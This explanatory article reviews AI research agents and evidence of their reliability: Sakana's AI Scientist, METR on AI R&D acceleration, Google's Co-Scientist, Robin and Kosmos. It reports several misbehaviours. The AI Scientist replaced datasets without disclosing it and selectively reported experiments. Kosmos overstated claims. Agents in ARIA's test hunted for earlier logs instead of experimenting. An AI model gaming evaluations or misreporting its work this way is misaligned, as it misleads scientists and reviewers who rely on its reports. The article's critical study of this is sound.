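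They first looked for data leakage, the use of test information in training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest cheating. Four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs scored 97% or more. The system had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, rather than looking at the test labels, and it sometimes failed to mention the replacement in its papers.

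Luo and colleagues also found no sign that either system picked whichever measure made its results look best, but both made careless choices. The AI Scientist was supposed to report at least one of two specified measures, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither. When it chose among 20 datasets and could see the best previous score on each, it made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.

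The clearest problem was **selective reporting**. Each system tries many experiments and uses a language model to choose which to pursue and report. Luo and colleagues gave that model sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst by training and validation scores. (Validation data are for choosing between methods, and held-out test data should be used only once, to measure the final choice.) When the test scores agreed with this ranking, the AI Scientist picked the top-ranked experiment 82% of the time and never picked the bottom-ranked one. When they reversed only the test scores, it picked the top-ranked experiment 31.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 49% of the time.

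This inflates results even if every number is genuine. If 20 methods all guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each should get about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The luckiest of the 20 will typically get about 53%, and a paper that reports only that method will seem to have found a small improvement. An agent that tries hundreds of variations has more chances to get lucky than a person who tries five. The remedy is to hide the test scores until the agent has chosen a method.

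Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice such problems. For each of the four kinds, they assembled 200 projects, half with the problem and half without. They had introduced some of the problems by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the paper alone and then with the code and the logs of everything the agent had done.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
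|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all problems | 51% | 74% |
| Selective reporting caught | 32% | 67% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged, all problems | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. Human reviewers, whom the study didn't test, might do better, but they can't see what the paper leaves out. If an agent ran 20 experiments and described one, the other 19 are only in the logs. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code for every AI-generated paper. That would help a great deal, though the model still missed a third of the selective reporting when it had the paper, logs and code.

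An agent's logs don't show whether its idea is new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 38% report some check for novelty, but none reports an independent test of whether its check works. A-Lab's claim of new materials failed for much the same reason.

### AI research inside the companies

Most of this evidence concerns agents running on models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are far more capable, and the companies that make them now use them heavily to build the next ones. These companies seldom publish the individual results, so outsiders can't count how many of an agent's claims held up when checked, but they can ask whether the models are improving faster.

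METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed answer. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

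The estimate is based largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data put the speedup between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later gains look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

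METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

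Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey of staff about their own productivity provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low,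 but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling of progress is much stronger evidence that AI is useful in research than a paper accepted at a workshop. But it is evidence about a company full of skilled people using AI, not about an agent working alone. Much of the gain also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. When an agent proposes a change to how a model trains, the company can train a model that way and see whether its scores improve. This test filters out ideas that only sound good, provided the scores measure what the company wants.

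In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

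The two statements can be reconciled. In that article, "recursive self-improvement" means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models, though the phrase suggests a system that rewrites itself. That fits the October finding that AI was automating parts of the work. Such help can matter a lot without significantly speeding up the whole process, if people or computing power still limit the pace. The lab may also have sped up since October. The report is better evidence than the interview, because Kavukcuoglu was explaining the success of a new line of products. According to 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he also said that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, because it might lose control of a superintelligent system.

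## Google's Co-Scientist: hypotheses chosen and tested by people

Google's Co-Scientist stops much earlier in the research process than Sakana's AI Scientist, which runs its own experiments and reviews its own papers. A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. People then choose which hypotheses to test, test them in a laboratory, and judge the results. Co-Scientist therefore works as an agent only while it develops hypotheses.

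*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and three projects that used it, on leukaemia, liver scarring and the spread of genes between bacteria. The system ran on Gemini 2.0, which is far behind Google's current models.

### A tournament of hypotheses

The scientist's goal can be a few sentences or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. A supervisor program divides the work among six agents, each of which is Gemini with different instructions:

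- **Generation** searches the web, reads papers and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
- **Reflection** reviews each hypothesis. In its most thorough review, it splits the hypothesis into separate assumptions and checks them one by one.
- **Ranking** compares hypotheses in pairs.
- **Proximity** groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
- **Evolution** combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. It leaves the originals in place, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
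- **Meta-review** looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. For example, if most reviews of a proposed brain drug ask whether it can get from the blood into the brain, later reviews will all check this.

The ranking works like a chess league. Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, and the Ranking agent picks a winner from each pair, after a simulated debate if both are near the top. The ratings then change according to the Elo system. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, A's expected score is:

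E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much a single match counts.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 beats one rated 1400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis had an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, so it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24 points and its opponent loses 24. If it had lost, it would have dropped 8 points.

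### What the ratings measure

A language model picks the winner of each match in Co-Scientist's tournament, whereas the rules determine who wins a game of chess. A high rating therefore means that the model tends to pick that hypothesis over others. Suppose a false hypothesis rests on a famous experiment that nobody has managed to repeat, and the model picks it over the true one in three matches out of four. The false hypothesis will end up about 191 points ahead (400 × log₁₀ 3). More matches would give a more precise estimate of that gap but would not correct the ranking.

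Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings across 203 research goals kept rising the longer the system ran. They interpret this as improving quality, but the Meta-review agent passes on lessons from earlier debates, so later hypotheses could also be rated higher because they are better at winning debates. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses overtook the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals in the ratings. Those ratings also came from the model, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent ground truth supports them.

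Google tested some of Co-Scientist's agents on questions with known answers. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the Reflection agent scored a right answer higher than a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sakana's Automated Reviewer separated accepted papers from rejected ones about equally well. The GPQA test used a small, fast version of Gemini 2.0, and a current model would probably do much better.

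The Reflection agent's novelty check did better. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that had already been published, which should get low novelty scores. Its average score for them was 6.1 out of 10 without web search and 2.4 with it. This is Google's own test, but it measures something that A-Lab and the AI Scientist were both weak at.

For 11 of the 15 goals, Google also asked the experts who had set them to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36. It also had the best average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

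Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is close to what chance would produce. If the experts had ranked the four outputs at random, each system would have averaged about 2.5, with a standard error of 0.34 over 11 goals, so Co-Scientist's lead over random ranking is less than half a standard error. The experts may well have had a real preference for it, but 11 goals are too few to show one, and Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions would need further studies.

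### Leukaemia drugs

Laboratory tests are better evidence than ratings or rankings. In the first project, Google had Co-Scientist look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs and then followed up its proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked proposals and picked five to test on leukaemia cells. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited the cells, and the other two had little or no effect. According to Gottweis and colleagues, an expert spent less than an hour writing the prompt for this work and about three hours reviewing the results.

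Three out of five is a good rate, but it applies to proposals that oncologists had already filtered, and the other 25 went untested. The study also had no comparison group, such as five drugs the oncologists had picked without Co-Scientist, so nobody knows how many of those would have worked.

The strongest of the three, the melanoma drug binimetinib, halved cell growth at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in most of the leukaemia lines. But doctors had already tried it on its own in leukaemia patients whose earlier treatments had failed, and it had done little for them. Co-Scientist suggested using it in newly diagnosed patients instead. When Google later had the system work through a list of clinical factors, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib avoids a common interaction with antifungal drugs. That reason is sensible, but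 these patients resemble the ones in the disappointing trial.

For a second round, Google asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three from the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist's own novelty review correctly included that earlier research.

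The standard measure of a drug's strength in cells is its *IC₅₀*, the concentration that cuts growth by half. A lower number means a stronger effect. A useful cancer drug should have a much lower IC₅₀ in cancer cells than in healthy ones, so that a dose can hit the cancer and spare the rest of the body. These were the results for KIRA6, with a last column that estimates the effect of a 100 nM dose from the simplest standard dose-response curve, dose / (dose + IC₅₀):

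| Cell line | IC₅₀ | Compared with the control | Estimated inhibition at 100 nM |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive | 91% |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times as sensitive | 41% |
| *TK6 (non-cancerous control)* | *180 nM* | | *36%* |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | about 5 times less sensitive | 10% |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | about 10 times less sensitive | 5% |

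Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control, which they call a potential therapeutic window. The window exists for only one of the four leukaemia lines. In NOMO-1 the difference is too small to be useful, and in HL-60 and MOLM-13 a dose large enough to stop the leukaemia would do more harm to the control cells. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. To find out, they would need to test more stem-like lines and more than one kind of healthy cell.

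The two drugs that failed in this round may not have been tested fairly. Their reported failures are in MOLM-13, the cell line on which KIRA6 was weakest. KIRA6 would also have looked like a failure if the laboratory had judged it by that line alone.

Google also tested seven drug combinations. Two drugs are *synergistic* if they do more together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, the researchers measured this with the combination index, which divides each drug's dose in the mixture by the dose that would have the same effect alone, then adds the two fractions. Suppose drug A alone halves growth at 10 nM and drug B alone does so at 20 nM. If 3 nM of A and 6 nM of B together halve growth, the index is 3/10 + 6/20 = 0.6, and anything below 1 counts as synergy. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but the results were mixed in KG-1a cells, where some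 of the drugs interfered with each other.

### Liver fibrosis: three drugs against two

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, studies liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. His laboratory grows *organoids*, small clusters of human liver cells that behave somewhat like a liver, and uses them to test whether a drug prevents scarring.

In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz said the published results came from a single, carefully prepared prompt. The prompt directed Co-Scientist to epigenomic effects, changes in how cells switch genes on and off without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of target and a drug for each. According to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), Peltz also chose two drugs himself because they were prominent in the research literature on the disease.

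Neither of Peltz's drugs helped. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs prevented scarring in the organoids and stimulated liver cells to regenerate. The best was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, which blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

This is the only one of the three projects that compared Co-Scientist's choices with a person's, and it tested only five drugs. If Co-Scientist were no better than Peltz at choosing drugs, there would still be a 3/10 chance that the two drugs that worked were both among its three, so luck could easily explain the result. Peltz is also only one person, and he helped Co-Scientist by telling it where to look.

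Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objected that all of the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic (*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, New Scientist). Peltz replied that his own two choices had even more evidence behind them, and they had failed. Google gave Peltz a small amount of money towards the tests.

Co-Scientist picked one of the successful drugs out of a very large literature in which other candidates looked stronger. DeepMind itself says the drug had already appeared in a handful of papers on liver fibrosis, so Co-Scientist didn't discover that it might work. Picking it out is useful to a laboratory that can test only five drugs, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a treatment nobody had considered.

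Across the leukaemia and liver projects, laboratories tested 11 individual drugs from Co-Scientist's lists, and six had the desired effect on cells. That is a good success rate for ideas that take so little effort to produce. These results don't show that any of the drugs will help patients, because a drug that works on cells may break down too quickly in the body or harm organs that weren't part of the tests.

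### A match with an unpublished discovery

The third project, which drew the most attention, concerns *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail fits only certain bacteria, so it limits which species a phage can infect.

José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA found inside bacteria that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI has the genes to build a head and pack itself inside, but none for a tail. Yet cf-PICIs have spread to many species, and for years the researchers couldn't explain how.

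Their experiments eventually showed that bursting cells release cf-PICI heads without tails, and that outside the cell these heads join with loose tails from various phages. The same head can therefore enter different species, depending on which tail it picks up. The researchers kept the finding secret because they wanted to patent it.

Costa was meanwhile trying Co-Scientist on a different question, but its hypotheses would have taken many months to test. The two men explain in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Penadés realised they could evaluate Co-Scientist sooner by asking it about the problem they had already solved. They gave it the question and some background, but none of their unpublished data.

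Two days later it returned five hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had got into his computer, which it hadn't. He also tried the question on other AI systems, and none came up with the answer.

Co-Scientist had no access to the new study, but it did have a large part of the answer, although Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) concluded that it could not have had any information about the result. New Scientist reported that the material for Co-Scientist included the group's 2023 paper, which described how cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The group then thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. But given that cf-PICIs occur in many species, and that the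 tail determines which species can be infected, it is easy to guess that they use many kinds of tail.

Penadés agrees that the pieces were available, telling New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits." On the podcast, he said his own group had taken so long to put them together because he, like other phage biologists, had always assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete particle with its tail already attached. His group had seen cells make plenty of cf-PICI heads that failed to infect anything, and blamed the recipient bacteria. Researchers had known for decades that heads from one mutant phage and tails from another can combine in a test tube. He thinks Co-Scientist had an advantage because it wasn't limited by this assumption about complete particles.

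The match was also only partial. Co-Scientist never proposed that the heads leave the cell without tails, which was the surprising part of the discovery. The researchers also asked it a follow-up question about how the particles form, and Penadés said "the reply was crap". It did suggest studying two proteins that connect the head to the tail, and the group already knew from its experiments that these proteins determine which tails fit.

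Headlines that compare Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' decade of work are therefore misleading. That work produced the 2023 paper that Co-Scientist relied on and the experiments showing that the idea was true. A laboratory given the five hypotheses without knowing the answer would still have had to test them. It might have saved a few years by starting with the first one, and Penadés believes his group would have.

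*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Cell* alongside the experimental study. It presents the exercise as a way to test AI without waiting the decades it can take to confirm a new hypothesis. The approach is sound and resembles the CASP blind trials that tested AlphaFold, but this test had only one target, and the background material contained much of the solution. A stronger version would collect a hundred unpublished findings from different laboratories, fix the background material in advance, and count how often the top hypothesis was right.

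One of Co-Scientist's other four hypotheses was that cf-PICIs might also spread by *conjugation*, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. This idea may turn out to be more interesting than the match. Penadés said that his group had never considered it, because everyone assumed that such elements travel by phage, but had started to investigate.

### Doubt, errors and outside users

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses without attaching tested probabilities to them. An oncologist reading the list of 30 drugs can see that the first one beat the tenth in simulated debates, but can't tell whether either drug has a 60% or a 6% chance of working. In *Conjecture Machines*, Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the project, points to AlphaFold's confidence scores as the example to follow, but nobody yet knows how to produce reliable scores for open-ended scientific reasoning.

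He also warns that one invented claim deep in a report can invalidate the whole report, and that it may take a specialist to notice. The reports can be hundreds of pages long, according to a 2025 feature in Nature. An expert who spends three hours on one can't check every claim, so the experiments that follow have to provide much of the protection against errors. In the drug projects, those experiments were quick and exposed the failures before anyone relied on them.

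Some of Co-Scientist's errors come from gaps in its sources. Gottweis and colleagues note that it depends on freely available papers, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls. It also has access to few negative results, because scientists seldom publish them. It could therefore recommend a drug that laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing the results.

The projects also covered a narrow range of science. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that Google presented only biological results, and that most of the hypotheses had the simple form "this drug will work for that". The other assistant in the headline is Robin, which also analyses experimental data.

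Penadés, Costa and Peltz used Co-Scientist as outside scientists, but they are also co-authors of Google's paper. There is still little evidence from people who had no part in the system's development. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced a version for individual researchers in May, names the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science division and the US national laboratories as early users, but gives no results from their work. Outsiders also can't rerun the original system, because Google has published the prompts and an outline of the logic but not the code.

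DeepMind has since begun giving independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for laboratory tests. If they report every hypothesis they test, including the failures, their results will provide a success rate that doesn't depend on which projects Google chose to publish.

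## Robin and Kosmos: agents that also analyse the data

Google's Co-Scientist produces a list of hypotheses and leaves the experiments and their interpretation to people. Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, also leaves the experiments to people, but it analyses the measurements they upload, suggests a follow-up experiment and proposes new candidates. Kosmos, a later system from a related company, spends hours searching a dataset for discoveries. Robin and Kosmos can both build on a result before anyone has read it, but they can also misinterpret it.

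### One disease, two rounds of drugs

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which the centre of the retina slowly breaks down. *Nature* published the final version of the study in May 2026.

Robin has three parts. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data. During the study, Robin could choose which to call next, but it nearly always called them in the same order, so the developers later replaced the choice with a fixed script.

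Given only the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that swallow and digest the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells. This process, called *phagocytosis*, weakens in macular degeneration, so Robin suggested looking for drugs that strengthen it. It then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way.

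FutureHouse's researchers tested the top candidates. They treated RPE cells with each drug for an hour, added beads that glow only once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin had asked for pieces of light-sensing cells, but beads were easier to get. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later account of the study, reports that one compound, Y-27632, nearly doubled the uptake. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

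Robin next recommended RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is. In the treated cells, a gene called ABCA1 was three times as active as usual. It makes a pump that moves fats out of the cell, and researchers had already proposed a related pump as a target in macular degeneration. The experiment doesn't show whether ABCA1 helps the cells swallow more or becomes more active because they do.

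Robin also used the first round of results to propose a second list of drugs. The best performer was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Another hit, KL001, acts on the cells' daily clock. Ghareeb (2026) writes in a post also titled *Robin* that nobody had used KL001 in humans or, to the team's knowledge, proposed it for this disease.

It is unclear how many drugs failed, because the sources give different numbers for the first round of tests. The preprint reports five candidates in the first round and ten in the second, while FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports ten in the first. The announcement is probably right, because the compounds listed in the preprint add up to 20 treatments. The three named hits would then be 15% of the total. As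 in Co-Scientist's leukaemia study, the researchers had no comparison group, so we don't know whether 15% is good.

### Ten analyses of the same data

The glow measurements come from a machine that passes cells one at a time through laser beams. Before averaging the glow, an analyst has to decide which signals came from single living cells and which came from debris, clumps or dead cells. Competent analysts sort the signals differently, and Finch's sorting varies between runs, even with identical data and instructions.

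Robin can therefore launch ten separate analyses and look for a consensus. If each run independently has a 20% chance of making a particular mistake, six or more of the ten will make it only about 0.6% of the time. For the RNA data, Finch combined eight runs and looked for genes that more than half had flagged.

Like A-Lab's 100 neural networks, though, the runs can all make the same mistake. They use the same language model and instructions, and Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch relies heavily on experts to write those instructions well.

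Their preprint contains a large discrepancy of this general kind. Finch's analysis showed that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold (a 650% increase), while a human analysis of the same data showed a 1.75-fold rise (75%). *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives a later figure from Robin of 1.89-fold, close to the human one.

Ripasudil works according to both analyses, but the preprint also presented it as an improvement on Y-27632 and cited this as evidence that Robin refines its ideas from one round to the next. In the later figures, the two drugs are about equally effective, even though the laboratory used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. A person found the discrepancy by redoing the analysis.

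### How new was the idea?

The preprint called ripasudil a novel treatment. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that other scientists soon pointed to earlier work, including a 2017 review, that had proposed ROCK blockers for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who wasn't involved, thought that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful.

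FutureHouse replied that nobody, to its knowledge, had proposed these drugs for the *dry* form of the disease. According to the preprint, the earlier suggestions concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow into the retina, and Robin proposed the drugs for a different reason, phagocytosis. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, took the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect as a sign that people believed it.

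FutureHouse is probably right about the narrow claim, but the finding was a small step from published work. One of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in sluggish RPE cells from human donors. Other papers had linked weak phagocytosis to macular degeneration. Robin connected the two, much as Co-Scientist connected published facts about phages. Moving from Y-27632 to an approved eye drug that blocks the same enzyme was sensible and fairly easy. KL001 is more plausibly new.

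All of this evidence comes from experiments lasting a few hours on cells in dishes, but the disease develops over years. The published study added tests in human retinal stem cells. Animal studies and clinical trials would still have to follow, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the researchers call for preclinical and clinical testing.

### Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025, as Rodriques and Hinks announced in *Kosmos* (2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds the results to a shared record, then uses the record to choose the next tasks. (Edison calls this record a "world model", but it isn't the kind that Bengio proposes for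 Scientist AI.)

An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses, according to the *Kosmos* technical report (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, a person would need 375 + 332 = 707 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Estimates from seven collaborating groups averaged six months. Both figures measure how much work Kosmos does, but a good scientist might have skipped much of it.

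To measure accuracy, Edison took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. The scientists reran analyses, searched the literature, or judged whether an interpretation followed from the results. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column applies the same rates to 100 statements, about the number in a long Kosmos report.

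| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | Expected errors in 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 8 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 5 |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 8 |
| *All* | *81 of 102* | *79.4%* | *21* |

Interpretations make up less than a fifth of the statements but contain more than a third of the errors. The sample is small, so the true accuracy of interpretations could plausibly be between 36% and 77%. Edison also chose the reports, which it calls representative.

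Two of the rejected statements come from a study of mice whose brains had been cooled. In one, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances, but it had mixed up the values for some of the mice, and the checker found no significant relationship. In the other, Kosmos reported that a certain class of fats made up 31.0% of the relevant molecules in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and interpreted this as an adaptation that could protect the brain. Untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%. The checker did not dispute the numbers but doubted that so small a difference meant anything.

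Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly on interpretation because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that it tends to overstate its claims.

These errors do more damage than their number suggests, because a report's conclusions are interpretations. The checkers were told to assume that the underlying results were correct, so the 57.9% doesn't account for conclusions that fail because of a faulty analysis. If a conclusion depends on three analyses, one fact from the literature and one interpretive step, and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 30%.

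Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the code or paper behind it. The links make checking easier, but they don't show which statements are doubtful. The type of statement is only a rough guide to where the errors are. Someone who checked just the 19 interpretations in a report of 100 statements would find about 8 of the 21 errors and miss the 13 among the other 81 statements.

Checking everything may still be worthwhile. By Edison's own time estimates, redoing the 54 analyses and rereading one paper for each of the 27 literature claims would take about 115 hours, or three working weeks. Thinking through the interpretations would add to that, but the work being checked would have taken four months to do.

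### The seven discoveries

Edison highlights seven discoveries from Kosmos, three that reproduce earlier human findings and four that it describes as new. One of those four concerns scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos used genetic data to look for proteins that influence the scarring, and 31 of the 32 it listed matched a human analysis. The top candidate on both lists was SOD2, a protein that seems to reduce scarring. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds. The calculation held up, but this explanation had much weaker support, because databases of predicted binding sites show no such site at that location.

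People helped Kosmos more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Collaborators cleaned and labelled the data. In an Alzheimer's study, they preferred the findings from an early stage of the run, so they wrote new titles and summaries for those findings before Kosmos produced the final report. The instructions for a solar-cell study included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one of the measurements.

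For two of the discoveries, Edison also had its data-analysis agent test the claim five times on the original data, and all five runs supported each claim. Kosmos uses the same agent, so the runs may repeat Kosmos's mistakes. Edison's tests on data from other research groups are better evidence. They also supported both claims, though the same agent did the analysis.

*How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, May 2026) says that several drug companies were using Kosmos and that Edison had improved it. The accuracy figures are for the 2025 version.

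### Tests by outsiders

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer by testing whether the genes it picked predicted the outcome better than genes picked at random.

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random picks that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts a cell's response to radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 76% |
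| OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34% |
| CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.4% |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Ranked 61% of pairs correctly | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat call the DNA-repair claim false, the CDO1 claim well supported and the prostate claim uncertain. The prostate genes ranked patients better than most random gene sets did, but 37% of random sets did just as well on another measure, the size of the difference in risk.

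Nusrat and Nusrat's verdicts on DNA repair and CDO1 are both too firm. Four cell lines can't settle much, since even a perfect match between two rankings of four items happens by luck one time in 24. The DNA-repair claim is therefore unsupported rather than refuted. In the CDO1 test, 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would have found one like this whether or not the gene mattered. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that using the same data as Kosmos is a limitation. New cell lines would be a fairer test.

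Another way to catch false patterns is to give an agent data with no real pattern in it. *OpenScientist* (2026) tested an open-source agent for biomedical research this way, using data on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the agent correctly rejected the patterns in randomised data, and its hypotheses from real data held up in a separate cohort of 162. This is a good design, but the agent's developers ran the test themselves, and some of them had worked on Kosmos.

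In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested an AI agent in five simulated worlds whose laws of nature they had invented, so they knew the right answers. They work at ARIA, a British government research funder, and built the agent, Albert, which proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Running on GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world, but no more than three of five in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

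Rowstron and Chadha scored the agents generously, counting the best of three runs and not subtracting points for false rules. If an agent has an even chance of finding each of five rules, it will average 2.5 per run, but its best run of three will average 3.4. A scientist using the agent would also have to separate the true rules from the false ones, and the score doesn't measure that difficulty. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so the researchers had to block access to the logs.

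Language models also make many errors in tests of ordinary data analysis. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 394 problems from studies that measure gene activity in single cells. Each problem covered one step of an analysis and had an answer that a program could check. The models got between 29% and 53% right, and accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points on some less-documented measuring technologies.

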